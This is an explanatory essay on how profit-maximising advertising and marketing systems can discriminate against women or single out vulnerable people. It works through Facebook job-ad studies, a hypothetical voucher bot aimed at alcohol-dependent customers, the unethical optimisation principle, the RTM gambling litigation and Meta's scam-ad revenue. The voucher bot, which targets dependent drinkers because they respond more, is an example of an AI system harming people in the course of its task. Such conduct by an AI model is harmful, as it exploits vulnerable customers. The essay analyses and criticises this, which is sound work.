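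The recommended bids are only a rough guide to real auction prices, and Lambrecht and Tucker could not randomise who saw the advert. But they found the same pattern on three other advertising platforms. The press account quoted in Marginal Revolution's *They modeled this* (2021) gives figures for a Google campaign that cost $181. Men got 38,000 views, at a price of 19 cents, and women got about 29,000, at 20 cents. The account calls these the price of showing the advert, but they are presumably prices per click, since $181 would otherwise have bought fewer than a thousand views. A 5% difference in price went with a 31% difference in views. The true difference in price may have been larger, since these prices come only from auctions the advertiser won.

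Price is not always the cause. Cecere, Jean and colleagues (*STEM and teens*, 2019) ran a similar advert aimed at high-school students, and girls saw it less often than boys even though the two cost the same to reach. For some schools, they used a version whose headings mentioned girls, and Facebook showed it less to everybody.

An advertiser could try to correct for the price gap by running separate campaigns for men and women and paying more for the women's. Lambrecht and Tucker tried this, but the platform rejected the advert because aiming a job advert at one sex breaks American employment law. The law is meant to stop employers from excluding women, but here it blocked an attempt to reach them. Publishing the algorithm's code would not have revealed the problem. Inspectors would probably have found a program that minimises the advertiser's costs, and to predict its effect they would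 have needed to know how much other advertisers, such as shampoo companies, pay for women's attention.

### Do skewed audiences reflect real interests?

Platforms can argue that they are only showing people what they want. Ali and colleagues accept that this may be true for music. Their advert for country albums reached an audience that was 80% white, and their advert for hip-hop albums reached one that was 13% white. Few people would call that a harm. If fewer women than men want to work in forestry, a forestry advert that goes mostly to men might also be a useful service.

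This argument doesn't fit the STEM advert, because women were more interested in it than men but saw it less. It fits better where the platform's prediction causes the skew, but the evidence there is harder to interpret.

Ali and colleagues tested whether viewers' reactions to an advert were steering its delivery. They took pictures likely to appeal to men or to women and made them about 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but a computer could still read the image data. When the researchers aimed the adverts at all American users, those with the invisible "male" pictures reached audiences that were roughly 60% male, compared with roughly 45% male for those with the "female" pictures. Viewers couldn't have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software had evidently classified the images itself and used that to decide who should get the adverts.

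The test shows that the platform predicted people's interest before anyone had responded, but not that its predictions were wrong. The software may have learned from earlier clicks that reflected a real average difference between men and women. Another experiment gives some reason to think it exaggerated the difference. The researchers swapped the pictures on a bodybuilding advert and a cosmetics advert after about six and a half hours. Within an hour, the proportions of men and women seeing each advert had reversed, but the rates at which men and women clicked did not change significantly.

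Even an accurate average is a poor guide to one person. A woman who wants to drive a lorry may never see the advert because other women didn't click on similar ones. When job adverts were printed, she could have bought the trade magazine that lorry drivers read. On Facebook she has no practical way to find out which adverts she is missing, and the employer, who may have wanted her application, doesn't know either. What people click on also depends partly on which careers they have heard about, so a platform that chooses adverts based on past interest will tend to preserve existing interests.

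An employer wants a good worker, and a click is only a proxy for that. People may click on a lumberjack advert out of curiosity, while a well-qualified applicant may scroll past because she assumes the firm wouldn't hire her. The argument from interest treats clicks as a measure of suitability, much as the hospital's tool treated cost as a measure of need.

### The European rulings

Global Witness, a campaign group, found similar skews outside the United States when it ran job adverts on Facebook in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Africa. Adverts for mechanics went mostly to men and adverts for preschool teachers mostly to women. HRD's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm* quotes one result in which women made up 79% of the audience for the preschool teacher advert. If the only cause were that women cost more to reach, both adverts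 should have skewed towards men, so Facebook's predictions of who would respond probably played a large part.

Global Witness and women's rights groups in the Netherlands and France complained to the two countries' equality bodies. On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta, Facebook's owner, had indirectly discriminated by sex. Indirect discrimination in European law is roughly equivalent to disparate impact in American law. The institute found that Facebook mainly showed women adverts for typically female professions, reinforcing stereotypes. According to *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, 2025), Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm to prevent this.

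According to KVIA, the institute also held that Meta had failed to show that its algorithm did not discriminate. In the Workday case, by contrast, the plaintiffs must prove what the software did, and they have struggled to get the records. Outsiders can buy a few adverts and count who sees them, but only Meta can examine the predictions and auctions behind millions of other adverts.

On 10 October 2025, France's Défenseur des Droits similarly found that Facebook's treatment of users was indirect discrimination based on sex. It gave Meta three months to outline corrective measures, according to Kumararajah's *Facebook's job ads ruling opens a new era of accountability*. Meta rejected the ruling in November (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). Meta had already agreed to correct its ad delivery under court supervision in the United States, but Global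 Witness' *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* notes that the settlement covers only American housing adverts, not job adverts.

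## Why does maximising profit single out people who can be harmed?

Women missed the STEM advert because reaching them cost more. A similar calculation, weighing a person's likely response against the cost of an offer, can single people out for far more attention than is good for them. Some invented figures for the imaginary drinks retailer show how.

### Fifty vouchers

The retailer has 1,000 customers, of whom 50 are dependent on alcohol. Its marketing bot can send any of them a voucher, which costs the retailer £1. An extra order adds a margin of £20 before that cost. The voucher has a 3% chance of prompting an extra order from an ordinary customer and a 45% chance with a dependent one, so the expected margin is £0.60 from an ordinary customer and £9 from a dependent one.

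| Who gets a voucher | Cost | Expected extra margin | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| All 1,000 customers | £1,000 | £1,020 | £20 |
| The 950 ordinary customers | £950 | £570 | −£380 |
| The 50 dependent customers | £50 | £450 | £400 |

If the bot's objective is profit, it will send vouchers to only those 50 people. It infers who they are from the size and timing of their orders, and for simplicity the example assumes that it makes no mistakes. A real model would make mistakes, but it could be wrong about nine recipients in ten and the vouchers would still make money. If *q* is the share of recipients who are dependent, the vouchers are profitable when 9*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*) > 1, which means *q* > 1/21.

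Targeting can harm dependent drinkers more than mass mailing does, even though vouchers sent to everybody would reach the same 50 drinkers. Mailing everybody loses money once a voucher costs more than £1.02, but a retailer who can predict which customers are dependent could spend up to £9 on each, and so press them much harder to buy.

The bot would make the same choice even if each voucher did the customer £30 worth of damage. A penalty can change that choice if someone includes it in the objective. The retailer makes £8 on each voucher sent to a dependent customer, so sending none is more profitable if the expected penalty exceeds £8 per voucher. The expected penalty is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If that chance is 1%, the fine would have to exceed £800 per voucher, or £40,000 for a mailing that earned £400.

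### The unethical optimisation principle

Beale, Battey and colleagues (2020) analysed a general version of this problem in *An unethical optimization principle*. They imagine a program that searches a large set of strategies for the one with the highest risk-adjusted return. A strategy is a complete rule for deciding how to treat a customer from what the company knows about her. One of their examples is a newspaper report that several British motor insurers quoted more for a driver called Mohammed Smith than for one called John Smith, with all other details the same.

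The true return *T* from a strategy *s* is

*T*(*s*) = *A*(*s*) − *C*(*s*) + *Q*(*s*).

*A* is the apparent return, which the program maximises. *C* is the cost of any penalty that people may later impose, such as a fine, compensation or a boycott, and the program has no information about it. *Q* covers all other errors in the forecast. Beale and colleagues call a strategy unethical, or "red", if *C* is above zero, and ethical, or "green", if it is zero.

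Suppose the expected penalty for sending a voucher to a dependent drinker is £12, but nobody has included it in the bot's objective. Then the apparent return *A* is £8, the omitted cost *C* is £12 and, if the forecast is otherwise right, the true return *T* is −£4. Sending nothing has an apparent and true return of zero. The bot sends the voucher because £8 is more than zero, and its owner loses an average of £4 per voucher.

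Beale and colleagues argue that programs will tend to make this kind of mistake. Rearranging the equation gives *A* = (*T* − *Q*) + *C*. They assume that *T* − *Q* has the same distribution among red and green strategies, which roughly means that unethical strategies are neither better nor worse for the company once it has paid the penalties. If so, red strategies must on average look better beforehand, by the size of the average penalty. Their apparent returns will usually be more spread out too, because penalties vary. A program that picks the highest apparent return is therefore disproportionately likely to pick a red strategy, unless its objective allows enough for penalties.

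### From a small share to a large chance

Let η be the share of available strategies that are unethical and *p* the probability that the program picks one of them. Beale and colleagues define the unethical odds ratio, written Υ (the Greek capital upsilon), as

Υ = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] ÷ [η / (1 − η)].

This is the odds that the program's choice is unethical, divided by the odds for a strategy picked at random. Multiplying both sides by η/(1 − η) gives *p*/(1 − *p*) = Υη/(1 − η), and solving for *p* gives

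*p* = Υη / (1 − η + Υη).

If 5% of strategies are unethical and Υ is 10, then *p* = 0.5 / (0.95 + 0.5), or about 34%. If only 1% are unethical, *p* is still about 9%. Removing most of the unethical strategies before the search begins lowers *p*, but by less than one might expect.

Υ depends on how much better the red strategies look and on how common extreme returns are. In Beale and colleagues' notation, Δ is the average red return minus the average green return, and red returns are 1 + γ times as spread out as green ones.

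Returns have thin tails if extreme values become rare very quickly, as they do under the normal bell curve. Suppose red and green returns both follow that curve with the same average, but red returns are 20% more spread out (γ = 0.2). A red strategy is then 2.1 times as likely as a green one to land more than two green standard deviations above the average, 4.6 times as likely at three, and 54 times as likely at five. As the program tries more strategies, the winning return rises, so the winner is more likely to be red. As the number of strategies grows without limit, *p* approaches 1, however small η is. With normal returns, this also happens if red strategies have the same spread as green ones but a higher average.

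With fat tails, huge returns are rare but not vanishingly so, as with book sales or investments in start-ups. In the standard example, the Pareto distribution, the share of green strategies with a return above *x* is *x*^(−ν), where a smaller ν (the Greek letter nu) means a fatter tail. If red returns are 1 + γ times as large, the share of red strategies above *x* is (1 + γ)^ν times the green share, and this ratio stays the same however high *x* is. So Υ does not grow without limit but settles at

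Υ = (1 + γ)^ν.

When ν = 7, Υ is 1.4 if γ is 0.05 and about 17 if γ is 0.5. If 5% of strategies are unethical, the program picks one of them about 7% of the time when γ is 0.05 and 47% of the time when γ is 0.5. A modest error in estimating γ can therefore make a large risk of unethical choices look small.

Beale and colleagues also ran simulations with 10,000 strategies, 10% of them unethical. The table shows how often the best-looking strategy was unethical. The last two columns use Student's *t* distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal curve.

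| Advantage of unethical strategies | Normal | Fatter tails (*t*, 12 degrees of freedom) | Very fat tails (*t*, 4 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Higher average (Δ = 0.5) | 41% | 20% | 12% |
| Wider spread (γ = 0.2) | 54% | 34% | 18% |
| Both | 87% | 50% | 21% |

Fat tails reduce the effect because the winner is often a strategy with one extremely high return, and that strategy may well be green. But if red returns have a fatter tail than green ones, a red strategy wins almost every time when the search is large enough. The same happens if returns have a ceiling that is higher for red strategies. A ceiling seems to describe the drinks retailer better, since there is a limit to how much even a dependent customer can buy.

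### How realistic are the assumptions?

In EPFL's *Ethics and AI*, Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, called the work "a really important paper" and repeated its claim that the result holds under mild conditions. Beale and colleagues call their set-up "deliberately oversimplified", and some of the conditions are not so mild when applied to a real business.

The main results assume that the returns of different strategies are independent. In practice, similar strategies earn similar amounts. A voucher sent at 10 p.m. will do about as well as one sent at 10.05, so a million possible strategies may amount to only a few hundred independent ones. If returns are normally distributed, this makes Υ smaller, because Υ grows with the number of independent strategies.

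How often the best-looking strategy is unethical also depends on which strategies resemble one another. In the simulation where this happened 87% of the time, if all 1,000 unethical strategies had been trivial variants of a single idea, they would have counted as one strategy against 9,000 ethical ones, and the best-looking strategy would have been unethical less than 1% of the time. If instead the ethical strategies had resembled one another, the figure would have been above 87%. Beale and colleagues suggest a way to estimate how many independent strategies there are, but they try it only on simulated data. Nobody seems to have measured Υ for a real company's pricing or marketing system.

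The unethical strategies must also look more profitable. Robert MacKay, one of the paper's authors, said in Axios' *Rooting out AI bias* that if there is an advantage to something people will see as unethical, "it is quite likely the machine learning is going to find it". According to the paper's appendix, there is reason to expect such an advantage because a company could presumably tweak any ethical strategy to make it a little more profitable but unethical.

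That is doubtful for some kinds of discrimination. Turning away capable women hurts an employer's business, so the red strategies look worse than the green ones, and optimising makes the employer less likely to choose them. Other discrimination can be profitable, as when an advertiser saves money by reaching fewer women. Exploitative targeting fits the condition almost by definition. The principle is therefore a better guide to exploitation than to discrimination, although the Mohammed Smith example involves discrimination.

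Heather Battey, another author, said in Dunning's *New mathematical principle used to prevent AI from making unethical decisions* that some commercial AI systems can greatly amplify the risk of unethical choices compared with a system that picks a strategy arbitrarily. But retailers don't pick marketing strategies arbitrarily. A human marketing director also looks for the highest return, and she may know who buys the most whisky. Υ measures the effect of searching for profit, whether a person or a program does the searching. A program can try many more strategies, which should make the effect stronger. The director might also drop the best-selling strategy because she is ashamed of it.

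### When nobody expects a penalty

The paper's definition of "unethical" is the hardest part to accept, because it covers only strategies that risk a penalty. If no regulator would fine the retailer for sending vouchers to alcoholics, and no customers would boycott it, *C* is zero and the strategy is green, even though the vouchers would harm the drinkers just as much.

The definition suits the paper's purpose, which is partly to protect companies from expensive mistakes. Beale and colleagues cite a total of $276 billion in fines and other penalties on Western banks for misconduct, including $62 billion over payment protection insurance. A bank would want to know if its software was likely to incur more penalties. But with this definition, the argument covers only cases in which the company's interests eventually coincide with its customers'.

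Without a penalty, the £8 apparent profit on each voucher is the true profit, so the bot is not making a mistake from its owner's point of view. The paper's proof that red strategies look better no longer applies, because it derives their advantage from the penalty. The voucher example needs neither that proof nor a search through thousands of strategies with random returns. Dependent drinkers top the list because they respond more often to vouchers, and comparing £9 with £1 is enough to show this.

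The remedy depends on whether a penalty is likely. If one is likely but missing from the objective, the retailer has a selfish reason to add it, and better forecasts of fines and boycotts would help both the company and its customers. If no penalty is likely, forecasting penalties accurately changes nothing, so someone must either create one or persuade the retailer to count the harm to customers as a cost in its own right. To stop the bot in the example, the retailer would have to value that harm at more than £8 per voucher or forbid such vouchers whatever they earn. Similarly, Beale and colleagues suggest that systems with very many strategies may need to reject unethical outcomes explicitly.

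*‘Hard AI Crime’*, an article on AI and criminal deterrence, argues that an AI agent fits the economist's assumption of a perfectly rational offender better than a human does. Designers build such an agent to choose whatever action it expects to score highest on a performance measure, such as the money a trading program gains or loses. A shopkeeper may refuse to sell to a drunk neighbour out of pity, without thinking of a fine. For a program like the voucher bot, pity and fines count only if they affect the score. Fines should therefore be unable to deter the program unless its designers include a realistic penalty in the score, in which case it should be easier to deter than a person.

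Timing makes a penalty harder to include. The bot learns from what happens within days of a message, but a fine may arrive years later, if at all, so its training records could contain thousands of profitable late-night orders and no penalties. Unlike the program that Beale and colleagues describe, a language model is trained on plenty of text about fines and scandals, but this knowledge would help only if it affected the model's choices.

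### When fooling buyers pays

The voucher example assumes that the retailer profits by pressuring vulnerable people. But a company that sells people things they regret buying might lose them as customers, so it may earn more by treating them well. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of when each approach is profitable.

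In the model, an online platform offers a user one of several products at a time, and she can learn whether a product is good or bad only by using it. Only bad products disappoint her, and they all do eventually, but some are "glossy", which means that something about them hides the bad news for a while. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of mobile games that let players win easily at first and later charge for extras. Hidden or delayed costs can have the same effect. The gloss wears off at a rate ρ (rho), so a low ρ means that the gloss lasts a long time.

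Before it has much data, the platform knows no more than the user does. It offers whichever product she thinks most likely to be good, and switches to the next when she is disappointed. The platform then learns from data on similar customers which products are glossy, and the user doesn't realise that it knows.

For example, suppose a good product is worth £1 to the user and a bad one is worth nothing. She thinks each of two products has a 50% chance of being good, so she will pay 50p for either. Half of all bad products are glossy, and no good ones are. The platform learns that product A is glossy, and therefore bad, while product B is not. That raises B's chance of being good to two in three.

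If gloss lasts for years, the platform does best by selling the user A, which is worthless. A will not disappoint her for a long time, and as her confidence grows the platform can raise the price from 50p towards 67p. B is probably good, but there is a one-in-three chance that it is bad, in which case she will soon find out and stop paying, so A is safer for the platform. If gloss lasts only days, A is sure to disappoint her almost at once, and the platform does better by offering B. In that case the same data help her, because without them the platform could not have told the two products apart.

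Acemoglu and colleagues prove the general result that the data raise the platform's expected profit whether gloss is short-lived or long-lived. The user also gains when it is short-lived, but loses when it is long-lived.

A wider choice of products normally helps a buyer, but it leaves her worse off if gloss lasts long, there are already enough products, and she has little idea beforehand which are better. More products then give the seller more opportunities to mislead her. In the example above, each product has a one-in-four chance of being glossy, so a platform with two products has at least one glossy product 44% of the time, and a platform with ten has at least one 94% of the time.

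The harm depends on the user not understanding what the platform knows. If she understood, she could treat an offer of any product other than the one she rated highest as a sign of manipulation and refuse it. That would stop the platform from using its data against her, but also from using them to steer her to better products.

The model is purely theoretical and includes no estimate of how long gloss lasts for any real product. In the model, the platform also knows for certain which products are glossy, although Acemoglu and colleagues say that their main results hold if it can only estimate this. The model suggests that manipulation should be most common where people are slow to regret a purchase, as with credit, subscriptions or gambling, and rarer where a bad purchase is obvious within a week.

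### Buyers who know better

A dependent drinker may know exactly what the next bottle will do to her and order it anyway. Gloss does not quite describe her case. *Data Privacy and Temptation* (Liu, Sockin and Xiong, 2020) comes closer, with a model that includes a "temptation good" that leaves every buyer worse off. Weak-willed people feel an urge to buy it, while strong-willed people ignore it.

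According to Liu and colleagues, a weak-willed person is worse off as soon as she gets the offer. She either buys something that harms her, if the temptation outweighs the price, or has to make the effort of refusing. An evaluation that counted only completed sales would miss the harm to people who refuse. In the voucher example, it would leave out the 55% of dependent customers who don't place an extra order, some of whom may have found resisting the offer distressing.

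In this model, data sharing helps sellers match people with ordinary goods they want, but it also helps sellers find people who cannot resist temptation. Liu and colleagues find that privacy laws that let people opt out may not protect the severely tempted, because those who share their data make everyone else less anonymous.

The drinks retailer shows how this could happen. Suppose 900 of the 950 ordinary customers share their data, perhaps in return for better wine recommendations, while the other 50 and all 50 dependent drinkers refuse. The retailer knows only that these 100 people refused, but half of them are dependent. It can send all 100 a voucher and expect to make £380, almost as much as if it had identified every dependent drinker. If nobody had shared any data, it could have made only the £20 from mailing everybody.

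*Data Privacy and Algorithmic Inequality* (2023), a later version by Liu and colleagues, applies the argument to predatory lending. Those who gain from sharing data are largely different people from those who lose by it, so an average over all customers could show a benefit even though borrowers with poor self-control end up worse off.

### Would competition help?

In many markets, a seller who treats customers badly loses them to a rival. That risk deters sellers less when customers don't notice the bad treatment or can't resist it. A drinks retailer that stopped sending its late-night vouchers would forgo £400 and might lose its dependent customers to a competitor whose bot still sent such vouchers.

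In Fuqua School of Business' *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers*, Makhdoumi said competition could make manipulation worse, because a user who joins several platforms gives each of them the chance to exploit the same information. He suggested limiting how far platforms may personalise their recommendations, though that would also limit helpful recommendations.

*A model of behavioral manipulation*, the Brookings Institution's summary of an earlier version of the model, also says it is uncertain whether competition would help. It says that warning users would probably not change their behaviour much, and that a cap on the size of platforms might be "too blunt a tool". To stop only the harmful offers, a regulator would have to tell them apart from the helpful ones, and it is not clear how she could do that without the platform's detailed information.

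## Have companies' systems targeted addicted or otherwise vulnerable customers?

The most detailed public evidence comes from a lawsuit against Sky Betting and Gaming (SBG), a British online betting company. SBG's marketing software classed a compulsive gambler as a high-value customer, and the company sent him personalised offers. Its safety checks never identified him as someone who should stop receiving them. The courts have not yet made a final ruling on whether any of this broke the law, or examined whether the offers made him lose more money.

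For alcohol and scam adverts, there is evidence about where the revenue comes from and how the targeting tools work, but much less about how a system treated any particular person.

### One gambler's file

The courts call the customer RTM to protect his identity. He had overcome his gambling problem by early 2019, and his claim covers roughly the two years before that. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling* reports that he lost more than £45,000 over ten years.

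RTM used subject access requests, which oblige an organisation to give people a copy of the data it holds about them, to learn how SBG had profiled him. The lawsuit then revealed much more. According to Computer Weekly's *High Court*, SBG kept about 500 data points on each customer's behaviour and updated them continually. Some were SBG's inferences, such as a customer's favourite time of day for gambling or whether he was "high value". Other companies supplied more data, including 19,000 data points from one firm. These counts show how closely SBG could watch customers, but not which details affected the offers they got.

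SBG's marketing team used the data to build propensity models. Decision Marketing, whose account draws partly on RTM's lawyers, describes three of them:

- One predicted which customers who bet on sport outside matches would also bet during them, so that the team could encourage the most receptive.
- Another predicted which bingo customers would play side games.
- A third flagged "abnormally high activity customers" for a particular product or game, so that SBG could improve its offers to them.

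The third model is the most like the imaginary drinks bot. Abnormally high activity could come from a rich enthusiast or from someone who can't stop, and a marketing team that only wants to know who should get a better offer doesn't need to tell them apart. SBG's witnesses accepted at trial that some of its most attractive "high-value" customers might also be among those most at risk of harm. The trial judge found "something of a continuous feedback loop" in the marketing, because the team used customers' responses to its campaigns in its modelling.

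SBG had a system for suppressing marketing to high-risk customers, but it never identified RTM as one. The judge found that SBG had set the financial triggers so high that someone on RTM's income could not realistically have reached them, although he was gambling more than he could afford. Suppose, for example, that a company stops marketing to anyone who loses £10,000 in a year. A man who earns £22,000 and loses £9,000 keeps getting offers, while a surgeon who loses £11,000 and can easily afford it gets none. A propensity model, by contrast, can detect the poorer man's behaviour however small his stakes are. SBG was therefore better at detecting that RTM would respond to offers than at detecting that he couldn't afford to.

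RTM claimed that SBG emailed him twice a day on average, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025). At that rate, he would have received about 1,000 emails between the end of July 2017, when the marketing started, and the end of 2018. SBG used the emails to offer him bonuses and new products, or to remind him how much he could have won.

### Did he agree to it?

British law generally forbids companies from sending marketing emails to individuals without their consent. It also requires consent for most cookies, the small files that websites store on visitors' devices to recognise them later. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the company has to prove it. The lawsuit therefore depended on what RTM had clicked and whether those clicks counted as consent.

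According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026), RTM activated his account in April 2017 and clicked "accept and close" on a cookie banner. (Bonne Terre is one of the two companies behind SBG.) SBG sent him no marketing until 28 July, about three months later. Its records show a change in his marketing preferences two days before that, which RTM did not remember making.

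In spring 2018, shortly before a stricter European privacy law took effect, SBG asked its customers to consent again. They had to scroll through the terms and conditions and tick two boxes, then scroll through a privacy notice and tick two more. Those already receiving marketing could then opt out or continue with their current preferences. SBG's records show that RTM ticked all four boxes and continued. He did not remember doing so, and said that if he had ticked the boxes, it would have been to make the material go away.

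### The ruling of January 2025

On 23 January 2025, Mrs Justice Collins Rice ruled in the High Court that RTM had not validly consented. She first considered whether he had understood and wanted what he was agreeing to and, if not, whether that was his own free choice. Busy customers who tick a box without reading the notice have chosen to stay uninformed, and the law can hold them to that choice. The judge also considered how good the company's evidence of consent was.

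She found that RTM had clicked on the cookie banner without thinking about it, and had little or no idea that SBG was feeding data about his behaviour into models. She accepted that he was "genuinely astounded" to learn of this. She also found that his gambling problem had impaired his freedom to choose. He may have wanted or even craved the marketing, but she considered the craving part of the problem, and his consent too closely tied to his compulsion to count as freely given.

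She thought SBG's 2018 consent process was good enough that a customer who ticked the boxes had probably made a real choice. But a company that relies on consent must be able to show that the individual who complains gave it, and the evidence suggested that RTM had not made a real choice. She called it perhaps "a fine balance" and limited her decision to his circumstances and that period.

The judge was making a legal point, not a moral one, when she called SBG's profiling "parasitic", a word that press reports emphasised. She meant that the profiling had no purpose for RTM apart from the marketing and depended on data that SBG had obtained for it, so it was unlawful if the marketing and the obtaining of the data were unlawful.

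SBG denied wrongdoing and argued that RTM had consented. After the ruling, a spokesperson told Decision Marketing that the company "fundamentally" disagreed and had made significant changes to its controls over the previous six years. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, had reprimanded SBG in September 2024 for using advertising cookies without consent for seven weeks in early 2023. The ICO found no evidence that SBG had deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers, but targeting can be exploitative without being deliberate.

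### The reversal of April 2026

SBG appealed, and on 21 April 2026 the Court of Appeal ruled for it on all five grounds. Lord Justice Warby wrote the judgment, and the other two judges agreed.

His main conclusion was that the test for consent is objective. The law defines consent as an "indication" of a person's wishes, which is something the person does and others can see. A company must prove that the customer gave this indication, usually by ticking a box, and that the choice it offered was free, specific, clearly explained and unambiguous. It does not have to prove what was in the customer's mind, and the customer's vulnerability is irrelevant.

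Warby argued that no company could in practice comply with the trial judge's test. However carefully a company designed its forms, some customer might have an addiction it could not know about, and its marketing to him would then be unlawful. Businesses outside gambling, such as alcohol sellers, would face the same problem. It could also arise without addiction, since a customer might have ticked the box because a blackmailer told him to.

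This argument is strong for a shop that knows little about its customers, but weaker for a company that has 500 data points on each of them and could at least look for signs of addiction. SBG and the ICO themselves proposed an exception, under which a gambling problem could affect consent if the company knew or ought to have known about it. The court rejected even this, reasoning that what the company knew can't determine whether the customer consented, and that such a test would bring back most of the uncertainty. Warby suggested that these cases might instead come under a separate rule that companies must use personal data fairly. If SBG knew or should have known that something was overpowering RTM's will, using his data for marketing might be unfair even though he had consented.

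The court also held that the trial had been unfair to SBG on this issue. RTM had never argued that his addiction invalidated his consent. The judge devised that analysis herself, and SBG had little chance to answer it.

| What the trial judge found | What the Court of Appeal did |
|---|---|
| SBG classed RTM as high-value and never suppressed its marketing to him | Nothing; SBG's grounds of appeal did not challenge this |
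| His gambling problem impaired his decisions | Held that this was irrelevant to consent |
| It was unclear what he did in July 2017 to start the marketing | Held that he most likely ticked a box to opt in |
| He did not validly consent | Set this aside because the judge had used the wrong test |
| SBG used cookies to send him personalised direct marketing | Set this aside because there was no evidence for it |
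| Profiling him for marketing was unlawful | Set this aside because the finding rested on the other errors |

SBG gave evidence that it used cookies to personalise adverts on social media and other websites, which RTM had not complained about. It built its customer profiles mostly from customers' transactions. This helps SBG legally, but it also means tighter rules on cookies would do little to stop this kind of profiling, because a betting company can learn most of what it needs from customers' bets.

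The ruling removes the finding that SBG broke the law, but it does not establish that SBG treated RTM lawfully. SBG accepted that its methods of getting consent to cookies before the 2018 changes were inadequate. Its lawyers also accepted that, without consent, a gambling company can't claim a legitimate interest in marketing to someone it has grounds to know is a problem gambler. The trial judge made no finding on whether SBG had such grounds.

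### What remains to be decided

The Court of Appeal said the case had to go back to the High Court, but it wanted further argument about which issues to send. A court still has to decide RTM's claims that SBG used his data unfairly, and that the data revealed a mental health problem and therefore needed extra protection.

RTM sought permission to appeal to the UK Supreme Court, which granted it in part on 28 September 2026. The court's case page, *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026), lists three issues. One is whether consent is purely objective, and the other two concern the Court of Appeal's procedure. The page does not show which issues the judges agreed to hear, so it is unclear whether the objective test is under review.

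The ICO changed its guidance on 4 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *UK Data Protection Consent* (2026), a company need not determine a customer's state of mind, and his consent may be valid even if the company knew he was vulnerable. But if the company knows, or reasonably ought to know, that he is in a vulnerable situation, it may be unable to rely on that consent, because using his data may be unfair.

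Much may therefore depend on what counts as knowing. If only actual knowledge counted, a company would be legally safer if it didn't look for addiction in its data. The words "ought to know" are meant to prevent this, but a court must still decide how much a company should infer from a model's output. A label such as "abnormally high activity" might be enough to require the company to check on the customer, or it might only show that he bets a lot.

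British courts have been cautious about this question in negligence cases, where a customer claims that the company failed in a duty to take care of him. *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators* (Evans, November 2026) reported that a ruling in the case of Luke Ashton had narrowed the circumstances in which an operator can be held to have known about a customer's disorder. Fairness in data protection is a different legal test, and courts need not apply the same limits to it.

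RTM's case fits the definition of exploitative targeting fairly well. SBG selected customers by how they behaved and responded, and the trial judge found that RTM's responsiveness to marketing was closely linked to his problem gambling. But this is one man's case, and the evidence was not intended to show how many of SBG's high-value customers were addicted. SBG could also have sent similar offers to many people who could afford their bets. Establishing a pattern would require comparing the marketing scores of customers with and without a gambling problem.

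### Who buys the alcohol?

Alcohol sellers earn much of their revenue from people who drink too much. In *How dependent is the alcohol industry on heavy drinking in England?*, Bhattacharya, Angus and colleagues (2018) estimated that people drinking above the government's guidelines provided 68% of the revenue from alcohol sales. The 4% of the population who drank at harmful levels provided 23%. On average, a person in that group therefore brought in about seven times as much revenue as a person outside it. If everyone had kept to the guidelines, revenue would have fallen by 38%.

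These figures show that companies have a motive to target heavy drinkers, but they don't show that any company did so. Heavy drinkers buy more alcohol, so revenue would be concentrated among them even if nobody advertised.

Because of that concentration, a common advertising tool could end up targeting vulnerable people. Platforms such as Facebook let an advertiser upload a list of its customers. The platform finds their accounts, works out what distinguishes them from other users, and builds a *look-alike audience* of people who resemble them. The advertiser can tell the platform how much each customer is worth, or upload only the most valuable ones.

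Suppose the imaginary drinks retailer has 1,000 customers, 5% of whom are dependent on alcohol. It uploads a list of the 100 customers who spend the most, and 40% of them are dependent. If dependent drinkers differ from other users in ways the platform can detect, such as being online late at night, the software will look for other people with those traits. The retailer has asked only for people like its best customers, and the platform can find them without knowing that many of those customers are dependent on alcohol. If the platform has no data related to dependence, the look-alike audience may contain few dependent drinkers.

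A shop's software can't easily identify people who are trying to drink less. If a woman with years of heavy purchases gave up alcohol in January, her sales records look the same as those of a valuable customer who has switched to another shop. Shops often send such customers their best discounts to win them back, so she may get them too.

Asking people who are trying not to drink what adverts they see can't show how the software treats them, because they will notice alcohol adverts that they used to scroll past. A better test would use the platform's records to compare the adverts delivered to them with those delivered to similar people who still drink or who never drank much. No court seems to have examined an alcohol company's marketing models as closely as the High Court examined SBG's.

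### Scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram

An advert auction, as described earlier, can send scams to the people most likely to fall for them. Internal documents indicate that Meta knew this. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described them in November 2025 in *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads, documents show*.

According to the documents, users who click on scam adverts are likely to see more of them, because Meta's system personalises adverts according to people's apparent interests. The system treats a click on an advert for a fake investment scheme as a sign of interest, just as it would a click on an advert for a tent.

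According to the documents, Meta projected in late 2024 that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. It estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day. Meta banned an advertiser only when its software calculated at least a 95% chance of fraud. It charged other suspicious advertisers more to discourage them, but this also brought in more money from those who paid.

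One document compared revenue with likely penalties, much as in the voucher example. Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months from the scam adverts that carried the highest legal risk. According to the document, this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators. If so, the expected penalty was too small to make the adverts unprofitable.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the documents gave a selective view that distorted the company's approach to fraud. He called the 10% estimate rough and too inclusive because it counted many legitimate adverts, but he gave no corrected figure. He added that users' reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. Those figures concern the overall number of scam adverts, so they don't show whether people who have already clicked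 on one are still shown disproportionately many.

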